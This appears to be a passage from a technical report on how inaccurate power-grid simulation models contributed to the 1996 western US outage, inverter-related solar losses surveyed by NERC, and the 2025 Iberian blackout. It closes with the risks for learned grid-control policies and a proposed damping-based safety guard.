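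The utilities also had warnings about the model. According to Hauer, a working group had reported nearly all of the model's faults some years earlier. Kosterev and colleagues acknowledged that the utilities had approved recommendations from two such groups without carrying them out. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) recounts that after the outage, the region's coordinating body required performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years. Operators also reduced one set of permitted power flows by 150 MW for the summer of 1997 because the standard program represented the direct-current line poorly. Lowering a decision tree's threshold is an easy way to add a similar margin, provided somebody knows roughly how wrong the simulator is.

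### Unexpected losses of solar generation

More recent failures involve inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar plants, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. A conventional generator is a heavy rotating machine whose response follows largely from its physics. An inverter's response depends much more on software settings, which an owner can change after submitting a model of the plant.

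After a short circuit elsewhere on the grid, inverters may briefly stop supplying current or disconnect, so the grid can lose power from many undamaged solar plants. *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability* describes four disturbances in California in which solar plants behaved in ways that had not appeared in the simulation models.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has since examined ten large disturbances. NERC (2025) reports a total unexpected loss of nearly 15,000 MW of output since 2016 and names poor modelling and poor study practices as contributing causes. It also asked owners for their equipment settings and, for 150 plants, compared these with the models. The table shows how often the values matched.

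| Setting | Owner's reported setting matches the owner's model file | Owner's reported setting matches the model of the whole interconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of the response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of the response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Frequency below which the plant responds | 42% | 35% |
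| Frequency above which the plant responds | 40% | 33% |
| Voltage at which the low-voltage mode starts | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which the high-voltage mode starts | 52% | 37% |

The low-voltage settings are probably the most worrying, because they strongly affect how much current a plant supplies after a short circuit. Suppose voltage falls to 85 per cent of normal near 20 solar plants of 100 MW each. If the real plants enter their low-voltage mode at 90 per cent but the simulated ones only at 80 per cent, the simulator will misrepresent the response of 2,000 MW of generation and may label an insecure state as secure.

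In these percentages, a trivial mismatch counts as much as a serious one. Some of the reported settings may also be wrong, since many owners did not have the data at hand and relied on manufacturers or consultants. The missing data is itself a problem, because nobody can accurately model a plant whose owner does not know its settings.

For the start of the low-voltage mode, the values that owners entered by hand for their models matched their model files in 93 per cent of cases, but the settings they reported for the equipment matched those files in only 38 per cent. Comparing only the two versions of the model would therefore have missed many of the differences between the models and the plants.

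A mismatch in inverter settings should be easy to correct, as with the signal equipment in the traffic benchmark Sim2Signal, but the survey shows that the real settings can be hard to obtain. Too few owners replied by the September 2024 deadline, so NERC extended it by two months. In the alert that followed in May 2025, NERC asked owners for models that represent the installed equipment as accurately as possible, according to pv magazine's *Level 3 alert for solar inverters from nation’s power grid reliability council* (2025). NERC points out that the essential actions in such an alert are voluntary.

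NERC also found that about two thirds of protection settings did not use the full capability of the inverters. A plant that disconnects earlier than necessary weakens the grid, but this is a separate problem from inaccurate models, because a simulator that uses the plant's actual setting will predict the disconnection. NERC's report does not mention any learned security rule, so these disturbances, too, are evidence about simulators and equipment.

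### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, it was the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage. Records of earlier blackouts there therefore contained no example of such a cascade from which to learn a rule.

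ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the media briefing on the official investigation, traces the start of the cascade to three groups of disconnections in southern and western Spain, which removed about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds. Each loss raised the voltage further, and more generators disconnected. Automatic defence plans cut off customers, but this could not stop a failure caused by high voltage.

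The briefing mentions modelling only as a keyword in its recommendations on oscillations, alongside damping, monitoring and detection. Neither the briefing nor the summary attributes the blackout to a faulty simulator, so neither is evidence of one. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, says more generally that planning voltage by simulation depends on accurate models and timely reassessment.

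According to the briefing, many protection settings departed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Some conventional generators also did not follow their required reactive power levels closely enough, although the panel leaves open whether they were exempt. Reactive power is the part of the power flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. If simulated generators meet every requirement, a rule learned from them may rely on voltage support that the real generators do not provide.

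Other equipment contributed even though it operated as designed. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power when producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 units at 50 MW, even if voltage is already too high. A simulator can easily represent this behaviour. Unchecked protection settings are harder to represent, though developers could include them in domain randomisation.

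The blackout also shows that poor measurements make simulators harder to check. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that too few synchronised sensors were in place to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the collapse. Kosterev and colleagues could test their model in detail only because the western grid had such recordings. ENTSO-E's briefing and summary do not mention any learned rule, so the blackout provides no direct evidence of how one would have performed.

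### Learned controllers

A learned security rule only classifies a state, and an operator can ignore it. Researchers also train policies that act on a simulated grid, for example by switching lines or shifting production between power plants. The *Dataset Generation Toolbox* paper cites work in this area, *Learning to run a power network with trust*.

The 1996 outage shows how a policy could do harm if it learned from an inaccurate simulator. After the McNary generators failed, automatic generation control raised output mainly at plants on the upper Columbia, far from the shortage. This was meant to restore frequency, but it put more load on the stressed lines and lowered voltages further. In the standard model, where the swings died out, this action might have received a high reward, and training could then have made a policy choose it more often.

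A developer could test for this by replaying the 1996 disturbance in the corrected simulator and penalising actions that worsen the swings, but the policy might then learn to avoid only that sequence of failures. A safety guard based on measured damping would offer some protection against other errors in the simulator. A guard that blocked any increase in southward flow whenever damping was below 4 per cent would have taken effect after the line failure at 14:52, almost an hour before the grid broke up. However, that threshold comes from looking back at a single day, and operators would need many more measurements to know how often the guard would intervene unnecessarily.
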